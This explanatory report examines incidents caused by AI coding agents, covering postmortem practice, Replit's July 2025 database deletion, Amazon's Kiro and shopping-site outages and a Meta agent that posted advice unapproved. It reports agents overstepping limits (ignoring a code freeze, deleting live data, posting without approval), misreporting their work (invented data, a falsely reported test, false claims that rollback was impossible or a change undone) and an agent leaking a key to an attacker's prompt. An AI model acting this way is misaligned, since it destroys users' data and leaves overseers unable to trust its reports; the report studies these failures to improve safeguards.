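# Incidents caused by AI agents in software operations, and how companies report and learn from them

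## What an agent incident is and how software failures are normally reported

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to use and uses their results to choose its next step. Some agents send email or make payments, while coding agents edit code and run commands for software developers. During 2025 and 2026, developers gave coding agents access to live systems such as cloud servers and customer databases, along with the credentials for them. Some of these agents deleted databases, caused outages or entered systems they had no permission to use. The public learns of such events from company reports, users' complaints and the press, which differ considerably in how much they can establish about what happened.

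### How a coding agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, turns that text into actions. The program combines the developer's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt, which it sends to the model. The model returns either a message for the developer or a request to use a tool, known as a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The program runs any tool call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One request from a developer can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The loop stops when the model produces a closing message, such as a note that it has added the requested file.

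The commands need access to do anything useful. A command that an agent runs on a developer's laptop normally has the same rights as one the developer types, and it can often read the access tokens stored there, which programs use in place of passwords. Codex limits this access with a sandbox, which restricts the files a command can change and whether it can reach the network. Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only the command-line tool that comes with Codex, and that tools the developer adds from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

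The prompt also tells the model when to ask the developer for approval. This is a weaker safeguard than a sandbox, which blocks a forbidden command whatever the model produces. An instruction works only if the model follows it, and only while it stays in the prompt. Models can take in a limited amount of text at once, so agents replace a long conversation with a shorter version when space runs out. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an email assistant that lost an instruction this way. Its user had told it to only suggest deletions, but that instruction was lost when the conversation was shortened, and the assistant deleted more than 200 emails.

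Earlier AI coding tools suggested lines or functions that had no effect until a developer accepted them, but an agent has usually run a bad command before anyone reads about it. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) identifies this shift from suggestion to execution as the main source of the risks it studies. In one case, taken from a bug report, a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up cloud services for a development dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month and duplicated other services, without warning about the cost. There was no crash or attack, and the developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30.

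### The arrangements around a live system

Software companies expect people to make mistakes, so they use several safeguards to keep those mistakes from reaching customers. The most basic is to run more than one copy of the system. Customers use the live copy, called production. Developers write and test their changes in a development or test copy, and many companies also keep a staging copy, which closely resembles production, for a final test before release. This protects customers only if the copies are separate. If a test program connects to the production database, for example, it is working on the live system.

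Software changes usually go through peer review, in which a second engineer reads them before they reach production. A team may also declare a code freeze, a period when nobody changes the live system, at delicate times such as the weeks before a holiday.

Many companies now also define their infrastructure in code. An engineer writes a file that lists the servers, networks and databases the company wants, and a tool such as Terraform creates, changes or removes the real ones to match. This makes a complicated system easy to rebuild, but it also means that one command can remove all of it.

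Backups are copies of data that a company can use to restore what it has lost. They help only if they are not deleted too, and they do not include anything customers entered after the latest backup was made.

The last buffer is least privilege, the rule that a person or program should have only the permissions its task needs. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in a 1975 paper on protecting information in computers. An agent whose token only lets it read a database cannot delete that database, even if it misunderstands its task. If a task needs a dangerous permission, a company can add a confirmation step, which requires a person to approve the action before it runs.

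Several of these buffers rely more on habit than on technical enforcement. A code freeze may be only an announcement, and peer review catches changes to the shared code but misses commands that someone runs directly against a database. An agent with command-line access and a production token can bypass both without meeting any technical obstacle.

### How companies report failures

During an outage, the first public account is usually the company's status page, a web page that shows which services are working. Its short entries tell customers what they can expect to see, often without explaining the cause.

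Inside the company, engineers give the event a severity level, commonly on a numbered scale with 1 as the worst. The level determines whom to wake and how senior the people in charge should be. Levels from different scales are not directly comparable. Al Hasan and Biswas grade agent failures from 1 to 5, with 5 as the worst, and consider the effort of repair as well as the damage. They give the $2,400 cloud bill a 5, while a company that ranks outages by the number of customers affected would rank it near the bottom.

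A fuller account comes afterwards in a postmortem, where the people who ran the system describe the failure, its causes and the changes made. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter from the company's book on keeping large services running, recommends deciding when to write one before anything goes wrong. Its common triggers include downtime that users notice, a slow recovery, a monitoring failure and any data loss. The data-loss criterion covers a deleted production database whether a person or an AI agent deleted it.

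Google and many other companies want postmortems to be blameless. Their writers assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, and then ask why that information was wrong or incomplete. Google traces the practice to health care and aviation and recommends it because people who fear punishment hide problems. Etsy (2016), introducing a guide for people who lead such reviews, links its approach to the "New View" of human error, a school of safety research. Etsy's *Blameless problem solving* describes meetings in which employees build a shared timeline of the event before they draw lessons or recommend changes.

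Google's *Example Postmortem* describes an invented failure of a Shakespeare search engine under the usual headings, such as summary, impact, root causes and trigger. A smaller invented case shows what goes under each one.

Suppose an engineer at a ticket seller runs a script at 10:04 to clear old test orders out of the staging database. Her terminal is still connected to production from a support task an hour before, so the script deletes 4,100 real orders. Customers start writing in at 10:15 to say their tickets have vanished. The company restores 3,790 orders from the previous night's backup, rebuilds the other 310 by hand from the payment processor's records, and finishes at 12:50.

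A good postmortem gives the timeline and the impact (2 hours and 46 minutes, 4,100 orders, none permanently lost). It treats the engineer's running a script in the wrong window as the trigger, because a report that stopped there would leave the company as exposed as before. Then it lists the conditions that let the trigger do damage. The terminal looked the same for both databases, and the script accepted either one. The support account could delete orders although support staff only needed to read them, which is a failure of least privilege. The mass deletion set off no alarm, so the company heard about it from customers. Backups ran only once a day. Each of these conditions gets a fix, with a named owner and a date. The postmortem also notes the role of luck, since the last 310 orders survived only because another company had kept a record of them.

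Nearly all of that list still applies when a coding agent takes the engineer's place, but the format has no agreed way to write about the agent. Google observes that a company cannot fix people but can fix the systems around them. An agent doesn't fit neatly into either category, because its supplier can change the model but the company that suffered the outage usually cannot. Some engineers also want agents to handle outages themselves, which requires permission to change production without asking. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, the reliability engineer Hochstein (2026) expects that this will often work, but that one day agents will make a complex failure worse before any person steps in. He writes that he has no idea how people will then respond to the agents' part in it.

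### Four kinds of event that people call AI incidents

News stories use "AI incident" for at least four different things.

- An agent acts through a tool and the action does the damage, as when a coding agent wipes a database.
- People ship code that an AI system wrote, and the code has a fault in it.
- A person follows an AI system's advice, and the advice is wrong.
- Somebody attacks an AI product, for example to steal the data or credentials it holds.

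This report covers incidents caused by agents' own actions and discusses other kinds where they are relevant. The main reason to separate them is that they need different fixes. Tighter permissions can limit the commands an agent runs directly, but they don't address bad code that a team has reviewed and released, which calls for better code review.

*The Agent Incident Registry*, a catalogue of public reports (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), draws similar lines. It records whether the agent acted, whether the AI was the target, or whether a person acted on the AI's output. A single event can fit more than one of these categories. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described a theft it suffered that March. One of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud server, behind a sign-in page. An AI system had written much of the application, and a fault in the code switched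 off the sign-in without warning. An attacker found the open page, prompted an agent to reveal the key that gave it access to AI models, and over three weeks used up credits worth about $600,000, which the model's developer had given METR for free. The agent leaked the key, but it did so at the prompting of an outsider, who got in because of AI-written code that a person had put online.

An agent incident is an event in which an agent, by its own action through a tool, caused harm or entered or changed a system without permission. It can occur without an attacker and without the agent disobeying instructions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is stricter and lists only cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. That excludes an agent that wipes the wrong database while trying to do its task, so totals from different catalogues do not count the same thing.

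Realised harm is damage that a real party suffered, not just damage shown to be possible. In June 2025 researchers demonstrated that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, pass data to an outsider. Kumar and colleagues class this as demonstrated only, because nobody documented harm to a customer, although a paper about the flaw has the term "real-world" exploit in its title.

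A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Companies use the term more loosely. METR applies it to the theft of the key, even though somebody used the credits. It also applies the term to an episode in May 2026 that does fit the strict definition. A flaw left unpublished evaluation data within reach of attackers, but on the evidence METR has, they never found it.

### How much weight a report can bear

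To choose which incidents to rebuild as tests, Wang and colleagues rank them by the strength of the evidence. A postmortem by the people who ran the system ranks highest, followed by confirmation from the vendor, the company that sells the product. Security advisories and researchers' disclosures come next, and mostly concern flaws that someone was looking for. The victim's account ranks below these, and news coverage without other evidence ranks last.

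This ranking reflects what each author can see. Those who ran the system have the logs, which record which command ran, when, and under whose credentials. But they also have a reputation to protect and sometimes partners to consider. METR, for example, showed its account to several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes in response. A vendor's confirmation, which is often against its own interest, establishes that the event happened but may be only a sentence or two long. Victims know what they lost and may still have the whole conversation with the agent, but they cannot see the vendor's side and may leave out their own mistakes. The ranking also depends on what the author examined. A small company that loses its own data is a victim, but if it goes through its logs and publishes the causes, its account is a first-party postmortem.

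Anonymous sources in the press are the hardest to use because readers cannot judge what an unnamed employee saw, though sometimes they are the only reason the public hears of an incident. Headlines can also be wrong about who was to blame. According to one, an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but Wang and colleagues report that the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Errors of detail are far more common. When the team checked 253 incident records against the most detailed source available, 168 matched and 76 needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. Two conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed. AI agents did most of this checking, so the counts may also contain errors. Even a record that matches its source may be wrong, because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, a quotation proves that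 somebody made a claim but not that every part of it is true.

Press reports of these incidents often quote the agent's "confession". A user discovers the damage and asks the agent why it did this, and the agent replies with a fluent apology that lists the rules it broke. The model produces this apology the same way it produces all its text, by continuing the conversation. It has no separate record of what led to the earlier command. If the user's question contains an accusation, the model can easily continue by accepting it, whether or not the accusation correctly explains what happened.

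Agents also get plain facts about their own work wrong. In another bug report that Al Hasan and Biswas collected, a developer had told Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to add new code and leave the existing code alone. The agent changed a configuration file anyway. When the developer objected, it said that it had undone the change and that no differences remained, but the file was still altered. Wang and colleagues measured how often agents' closing messages omit or deny harm, and they do not accept such messages as evidence.

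The record of the commands and their outputs, together with the state of the system afterwards, is much better evidence. Agents seem to have left that record intact so far. None of the 44 incidents in METR's list involved an agent taking effective steps to erase evidence from its transcripts or other logs, although METR relies mostly on public reporting and cannot rule out worse cases that companies missed or did not disclose.

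## Replit, July 2025: an agent deletes a database during a code freeze

In July 2025 a coding agent deleted an app's database after its user, Jason Lemkin, had told it not to change anything. The agent belonged to Replit, which runs an online platform for building and publishing apps. Lemkin got the data back within about two days. He was posting about the project on X almost daily, so the public learned of a loss that might otherwise have been known only to him and Replit.

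### Nine days of vibe coding

Lemkin is an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community and events business for people who start software companies. He was trying out vibe coding, in which a person describes an app in ordinary language and an AI system writes it. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, he wanted "a commercial grade app" and spent about 100 hours on it. The Stack reported that the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

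The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) reproduces many of his posts. The early ones are enthusiastic. He had a prototype within hours. In three and a half days he ran up $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan, and wrote that he was not even mad.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, and SFist (2025) describes a standing instruction for the agent to show him every proposed change before making it. In an 18 July post quoted in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, he said he had gone back to work early the day before "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes". By evening, he and the agent had rewritten the app's core pages. Then the agent deleted the production database. SaaStr later put the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

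Lemkin said he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but it is not quite clear what about. SaaStr's account connects the warnings with the freeze, while The Register quotes the figure from a video, directly after mentioning records the agent had invented.

### What the agent said afterwards

Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the database, and posted screenshots of its replies. Gizmodo reported that the agent wrote that it had "panicked" when it saw what looked like an empty database and had run a command without authorisation. Fortune quotes it as saying "I destroyed months of work in seconds". The app was nine days old, though the contact records may have taken longer to collect. When Lemkin asked for a severity score out of 100, the agent rated the incident 95, according to Slashdot's *Replit Wiped Production Database, Faked Data to Cover Bugs, SaaStr Founder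 Says*.

Most of the agent's account is the kind of confession that any accusing question can get from a model, and it explains little. The remark about an empty database is more interesting because investigators could check it against logs. If the agent's queries did return nothing, it may have been looking in the wrong place, or the records may have disappeared before the command it confessed to running. Neither Replit nor Lemkin appears to have published logs that would settle this.

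Lemkin's posts, as quoted in The Register, suggest that the agent was inventing data before it deleted the database, although several reports state that it did so to hide the deletion. He complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and that it had misreported the result of a unit test, a small automatic check on one piece of code. The Register treats a database of 4,000 fictional people as a separate error. Lemkin also said that the agent "hid and lied about" the deletion, but the best-documented false statement after the event was about recovering the data.

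The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, could not restore it. On 19 July he wrote that the rollback had worked. Gizmodo says Lemkin carried it out, while a Fast Company article, as quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit. Both could be describing Lemkin's use of Replit's rollback function.

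Recovery was possible because Neon, the company that supplied the databases, kept a history of every change, typically for up to seven days, and Replit could rewind a database to any moment in that period. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described rollbacks that included database changes. But according to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, and a model can still answer confidently without the relevant documentation. The agent's wrong answer could have done more damage than the deletion, because a customer who believed it might have let the seven days run out. Lemkin told Fortune that in hindsight he would have challenged the agent's claim.

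### Why the freeze did not hold

At the time, Replit apps normally used one database for both development and production, so the agent experimented on the same database that the published app used. Lemkin had assumed the databases were separate, and SaaStr lists this as its own mistake. Other customers had noticed the shared database. In *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, a thread on Replit's forum, a new user asked how to protect live data during an update and learned that Replit did not directly support separate databases. Some people connected a second, external database. One who tried this reported in another thread, *Change Management on Deployed Apps*, that the agent had deleted their database during the attempt, though they recovered it.

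A single database was simpler for beginners. If an app that stores names and addresses also needs phone numbers, the agent can add a column and the live app has it immediately. With two databases, someone has to repeat the change on the live copy without damaging its records, which is called a migration. Plushcap's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, a summary of a post by one of Replit's engineers, gives this simplicity as the benefit of the original design.

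In a December 2025 post, *Inside Replit's Snapshot Engine*, Replit said it had learned early in the agent's development that direct database access was risky because an agent might irreversibly alter or drop the database. The post describes snapshots and isolated copies that make changes reversible. Snapshots are a good way to recover from a deletion but do not prevent it.

Lemkin's freeze existed only as text in the prompt. Nothing checked the agent's tool calls against it before they ran. Lemkin tried another freeze on 20 July and wrote that the agent broke it within seconds. He concluded that nobody could enforce a freeze in this kind of app.

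An enforced limit blocks a forbidden action when the agent attempts it, whereas an instruction only makes the attempt less likely. If the agent had connected to the live data through a read-only account, it might still have issued the same delete command after the same apparently empty result, but the database would have rejected it. A company can enforce a code freeze in a similar way by locking the shared copy of the code and turning off publishing.

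Someone must set up an agent's limits in advance, and those limits also block useful work. For example, an agent that can only read live data cannot correct a customer's misspelled address. These drawbacks help to explain why a product for beginners had so few limits.

### What Replit promised and what it shipped

According to Gizmodo, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on X on Monday 21 July. He confirmed that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, and said this was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He wrote that over the weekend Replit had begun separating development from production databases "to prevent this categorically", and that staging environments and a planning-only mode were on the way. NDTV also quotes a promise to refund Lemkin and to conduct a postmortem.

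Replit's release notes and its current documentation make it possible to check most of these promises.

| Promise or announcement | What followed |
|---|---|
| Separate databases | A test version for new apps in July 2025, with wider coverage in stages until June 2026 |
| Planning-only mode | Plan mode, September 2025 |
| Agent access to Replit's documentation | August 2025 |
| Staging environments | Current documentation describes a temporary copy of the live app for testing changes |
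| One-click restore | Already available when the deletion happened |
| Refund | No public confirmation from Replit or Lemkin is known |
| Postmortem | A short post about new features, but apparently no full postmortem |

Replit's main repair was to separate the databases, which took much longer than a weekend. The first version arrived on the Monday, according to Tessl, a company that makes tools for AI coding. Replit's launch post, as summarised in Plushcap's *Introducing a safer way to Vibe Code with Replit Databases*, described a beta for new apps that would later reach all users. Replit's *August 1, 2025* (2025) release notes describe a new screen that made the two databases easier to tell apart.

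In December 2025, Replit made a new database system the default for new apps (Replit, 2025). The new system automatically creates a production database when a customer publishes an app that has data in it. On the older system, customers have to choose that option in the publishing settings. Some copied apps continued to share a database with the original app, and Replit set 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the deletion, as the date for shutting those databases down.

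Replit states in its documentation that the agent can no longer modify the production database and reads live data through a read-only copy. The agent can still affect live data indirectly, because if it removes a column or table in development, publishing the app also removes it from production. Replit warns the customer about changes that could destroy data and waits for approval, but this safeguard works only if the customer understands the warning. Many of Replit's customers have never worked with a database, so some will probably approve a removal that they do not understand.

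Restoring data has also become more complicated. Replit says that a rollback now restores the database only if the customer selects it, and that production data must be restored separately.

Replit announced Plan mode in its release notes, *September 5, 2025* (2025). The mode lets a customer discuss and plan work with the agent while blocking changes to code, according to Plushcap's *Introducing Plan Mode*. This would have helped Lemkin, who wanted to keep asking questions during the freeze. SaaStr doubted that such a mode would be a true code freeze. That doubt seems fair, because the block presumably ends when the customer switches back to building.

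### How good the record is

The main fact, that the agent deleted the database, is well established. Lemkin reported it within a day, and Replit confirmed it within a few more days, against its own interest.

The evidence for the details is much weaker. Lemkin chose which screenshots to post, and The Stack noted that he published neither his exact prompts nor the whole sequence of events. It also questioned the use of the word "production" for what it called a pet project. SaaStr describes an app that it was still "working to build", and the reports do not mention any customers losing service.

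Replit could have filled these gaps, but the closest it came seems to be a 589-word post, summarised in Plushcap's *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*. The post names Lemkin's case and lists new features meant to prevent another like it. A postmortem of the kind Google recommends would also have included a timeline, the command and the permissions it ran with, and an explanation of why the database looked empty. It might also have disclosed how many other customers had lost data in the same way, a reasonable question given the forum thread.

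Without such an account, mistakes have entered the collections that researchers use. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, an AI-generated entry there, claims "permanent data loss", which Lemkin's post of 19 July contradicts. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page dates the incident to 18 July, a day later than Lemkin's own post does.

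### Did the agent disobey, or did the platform let it?

Lemkin's posts support the view that the agent disobeyed. He had told it to stop, it had ignored earlier freezes, and it ignored another one three days later. On this view, the model's behaviour was at fault, and the remedy is a model that follows instructions more reliably.

Masad's statement that the deletion "should never be possible" implies that the platform should have blocked it even when the agent made a mistake. The Stack partly blamed Lemkin for believing the agent instead of reading the manual, and Lemkin had kept working on live data with an agent that he knew ignored freezes. But Replit advertised itself as "the safest place for vibe coding" and promoted a success story about a customer with "0 coding skills". Customers without coding skills have no reason to ask whether the preview and the live app share a database.

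Both accounts can be true, but the one about the platform has better evidence. It rests on Masad's confirmation and on how the product worked, while the case for disobedience depends on selected screenshots of a conversation that no outsider has read in full. The platform explanation also led to a fix that Replit could make itself. Replit did not train the models its agent ran on, and by Lemkin's count eleven warnings in capitals had already failed, which showed that another would do little.

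Separate databases would not have solved every problem Lemkin complained about. An agent without access to live data can still edit code during a freeze, invent records or misreport a test. It is hard to tell from one case how much the shared database contributed and how much the model did, so researchers later rebuilt the incident under controlled conditions. Replit's fix also protected only its own customers. DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, two small companies that used other tools, lost their production data to agents in early 2026.

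## Amazon and Meta, December 2025 to March 2026: incidents known through the press

Lemkin was a customer, so he could tell the public about the Replit deletion himself. Over the following winter, Amazon and Meta had failures inside their own systems, where only employees could see what the AI tools had done. The public learned of these failures from employees who talked to reporters or from internal documents that reporters obtained. Both companies then confirmed that incidents had occurred, and both attributed the decisive step to a person.

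### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, a service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, stopped working. The Financial Times first reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises the newspaper's report, engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to change a customer-facing system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the outage lasted 13 hours.

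An environment here is a running copy of a system. Engineers often delete one on purpose, because rebuilding it from code can be quicker than finding the fault. In production, though, customers lose the service until the new copy works, so Kiro may have applied an ordinary repair in the wrong place. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, writes that Kiro tore down and replaced the system through CloudFormation, Amazon's counterpart to Terraform, but gives no source for that detail.

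Several Amazon employees also told the newspaper about an earlier outage involving Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI coding tools. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". The coverage does not identify the system, the change or the length of the interruption. The date is also unclear, because Reuters places both outages in December, while The Decoder gives that month only for the Kiro outage.

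The Financial Times also reported that AWS treated the tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. In both cases, the engineer did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

### Amazon's reply

Amazon first responded with statements to reporters. On 20 February it published a post called *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*, which GeekWire described as unusually pointed.

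In the post, Amazon blames the interruption on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says that somebody had wrongly set up a role, which is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on in AWS. The outage affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending on cloud services. Computing, storage and databases kept running, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. The company argues that any developer tool, or an engineer working by hand, could have caused the same outage.

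In the post, Amazon places the outage in one of its 39 regions worldwide. In its statement to The Decoder, AWS placed it in one of its two regions in mainland China. Both descriptions can be correct, but the first makes the outage sound smaller to a customer in China. Amazon also calls the interruption "brief" without giving a duration, and it has not publicly disputed the figure of 13 hours.

Amazon's answer about the Amazon Q outage changed during the day. In the original newspaper story, Amazon acknowledged another incident but said it had not affected any customer-facing AWS service. Amazon's post called the claim that a second event had hit AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event did happen, but in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

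### What both sides accept

The two accounts overlap more than the word "correcting" suggests.

| Point | The newspaper's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Service affected | A customer-facing system | AWS Cost Explorer in one mainland China region |
| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| Use of AI | Kiro deleted and recreated the environment | AI tools were involved, by "coincidence" |
| Permissions | The agent had the engineer's permissions | The engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
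| Second approval | Not needed | Peer review became mandatory afterwards |
| Another outage | Yes, involving Amazon Q Developer | Yes, but outside AWS |
| Cause | Engineers let an agent work without intervening | A person's mistake with access controls |

Amazon has conceded two points only implicitly. It has not said that the December change went ahead without a second approval, but it would have had little reason to make peer review mandatory afterwards if the engineer had already needed it. It also has not confirmed the newspaper's most striking claim, that Kiro deleted the environment. In its post, Amazon explains why the deletion was possible but does not say what Kiro did.

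That claim rests on anonymous sources, and outsiders cannot tell whether any of them had seen the logs. Researchers later tried and failed to recreate the Kiro deletion as a controlled test, so there is no independent check on the claim. Amazon has the logs, but it sells Kiro to other companies, so it has a commercial reason to prefer an explanation that does not involve the agent's judgement.

An internal document could probably settle most of this. According to the Financial Times, Amazon wrote a Correction of Error, its version of a postmortem, about this outage. Amazon has not published the document. Quinn, a longtime commentator on AWS, says Amazon normally handles an outage with a terse entry on its status page and, if the outage is serious, a public summary of what went wrong. He cannot remember Amazon ever publishing a demand that a newspaper correct its coverage of a routine outage.

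### Can it be both user error and agent error?

Amazon's position, in GeekWire's summary, is that this was "user error, not AI error". But user error and agent error can both be present, because they describe different parts of the incident. In a postmortem's terms, the trigger was the deletion, and the conditions that let it do damage were a role with too many permissions and the lack of a second approval. The service would probably have stayed up if Kiro had chosen a smaller repair, if the role had not allowed the deletion, or if a colleague had looked at the plan and objected.

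Amazon is right that a script or a tired engineer with the same role could have deleted the same environment, which is a good reason to fix the role. But an engineer who had worked on Cost Explorer for a while would probably have known that customers were using it and hesitated before deleting it. To an agent, deletion can look like a reasonable repair if neither its prompt nor its tools' output makes clear that the system is live.

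Agents and engineers should be compared on how often they make such mistakes when they have the same access and similar tasks. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Outsiders cannot check this because Amazon did not publish how many changes were made with and without the tools, or how many of each went wrong.

It's also unclear who the "user" was. One person may have set up the role and another may have run Kiro. If the engineer who ran it didn't know how much the role allowed, letting the agent work was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight, and the mistake was made by whoever managed the permissions. Quinn, a columnist with a taste for mockery, makes his harshest criticism when he says Amazon put the reputation of its AI tool ahead of its engineers. The criticism is fair, because blameless reviews are meant to avoid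 verdicts like "user error".

AWS says that, by default, Kiro requests authorisation before taking any action, and that users configure which actions it can take. Either somebody had allowed Kiro to make this kind of change without requesting authorisation, or an engineer approved the deletion. In the first case, AWS could prevent engineers from relaxing the default in production. In the second, the safeguard worked as designed, but the engineer did not understand the request or did not read it. The senior employee's remark about engineers not intervening fits the first explanation better, but Amazon has not said which is correct.

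### What Amazon changed

Amazon says it added "numerous safeguards" after the December outage, including mandatory peer review for production access. The Decoder also mentions staff training, and argues that these measures are hard to reconcile with the claim of user error. That inference seems weak, because peer review is a standard protection against human mistakes. The new rule does suggest that the lack of a second approval mattered.

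How well the review rule works with an agent depends on what the reviewer sees. Amazon describes the rule as covering production access. If a colleague approves an engineer's access for an afternoon, and the engineer then starts an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls, nobody has reviewed the deletion among them. Reviewing each destructive change would catch the deletion but take much more of the reviewers' time. Amazon does not explain in its public statements which kind of review it introduced. Presumably it also corrected the role, which would be the most direct fix, but it does not say so.

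### The March meeting about Amazon's shopping site

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in a week. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes the worst as a six-hour failure on a Thursday that left shoppers unable to check out or see prices and account details. Amazon attributed it to a faulty software deployment. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the site's infrastructure, told staff that the site's availability had "not been good recently" and asked them to attend a weekly operations meeting that was normally optional.

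Reporters from the Financial Times and CNBC saw internal documents prepared for the meeting. According to Futurism's *Amazon Admits Extensive AI Use Is Wreaking Havoc on Its Core Business*, a briefing note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" (engineers' slang for a failure that spreads widely) and "Gen-AI assisted changes". It listed "novel GenAI usage for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established" as a contributing factor. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* adds that the note tied only some of the incidents to AI coding tools.

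Someone removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Roytburg reports that the Financial Times had seen both versions, while Fortune (2026), six days later, credits CNBC with reporting the deletion. The reports do not establish why the reference was removed. A manager may have found that the claim was wrong or expected it to leak.

Amazon answered with another correction on 11 March. It wrote that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, none had involved AI-written code, and AWS was not affected. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon also noted that the Financial Times had already corrected some of its initial claims.

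The reply and the briefing note don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different periods. Amazon's count of one applies to the outages the team reviewed, which happened within a week, while Roytburg reports that the pattern in the note went back to the third quarter of the previous year. It's possible that only one of the four incidents that week involved AI while several of the earlier ones did. The reply and the note also use different terms. An "AI-assisted change" could be anything from a line of suggested code an engineer accepted to a change an agent made by itself, and Amazon's denial about "AI-written code" covers only part of that range.

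Amazon's statement that in the single case involving AI tools "the cause was unrelated to AI" is hard to accept, because by its own account the engineer acted on wrong advice from an AI tool. The company said instead that its systems had allowed a user error to have "broader impact than it should have". Weak safeguards explain why the damage spread, but the tool's advice helps to explain why the engineer made the error. The use of AI may even have hidden a warning sign, since an AI tool's summary of an old wiki page may leave out the date, while an engineer who opens the page can often see that nobody has edited it for years.

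The Financial Times and Amazon also disagree about what changed. Treadwell told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to sign off AI-assisted changes, according to the Financial Times. Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. It said only that it had fixed the issue and updated its internal guidance. CNBC quoted Treadwell as promising "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. A rule that slowed down every change to those parts, whether a person or an AI wrote it, would fit both his promise and Amazon's denial, but the text of the rule is not public.

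Either version requires human reviewers. Amazon had cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October and another 16,000 in January, and several commentators pointed out that it was asking for more oversight from a smaller staff. It was also encouraging engineers to produce more with AI, and reportedly had a target for 80 percent of developers to use it for coding every week. Terkowitz (2026) later announced a revised guideline that puts the outcome of engineers' work above their choice of tools, in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*.

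The March outages are poor evidence about agents specifically. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* presents them as a lesson in managing agents, but no public report identifies an agent that changed the shopping site by itself. The briefing note is mainly about code and other changes that people made with AI's help and then released. In the wiki case, an engineer acted on advice from an AI. Roytburg quotes Amazon as attributing that advice to "an agent", although Amazon's post now reads "an AI tool". Tighter permissions for agents would not have prevented the engineer's mistake, but up-to-date documentation and a limit on how far one engineer's change can spread might have.

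### Meta: an agent answers a question

The Information, a technology news site, first reported a similar chain of events at Meta in March 2026, under the headline "Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert", after seeing internal messages and an incident report. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer had asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The incident began when the agent posted an answer to the forum without the engineer's approval.

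The answer was wrong, and a second employee followed it. For nearly two hours, employees without the proper authorisation could reach systems that held sensitive company and user data, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* puts the time at over two hours. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, the second-highest level on its scale. At Amazon, Sev 1 is the most severe level, according to Roytburg.

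Meta confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled" and that it had no evidence of anyone exploiting the access or making data public. According to Futurism's *Panic Stations*, the spokesperson stressed that the agent itself had made no technical changes. The forum post was labeled as AI-generated, so the employee who followed it had some warning.

The public account leaves out what the advice was, why one employee could expose so much data by following it, and how the agent came to post. The engineer may have expected a confirmation prompt, or the tool may have had no confirmation step for forum posts. "Rogue" suggests that the agent broke a rule, but the reports do not mention an instruction that it disobeyed. An agent with permission to post would have produced the same result if the engineer had assumed that it would only reply to him.

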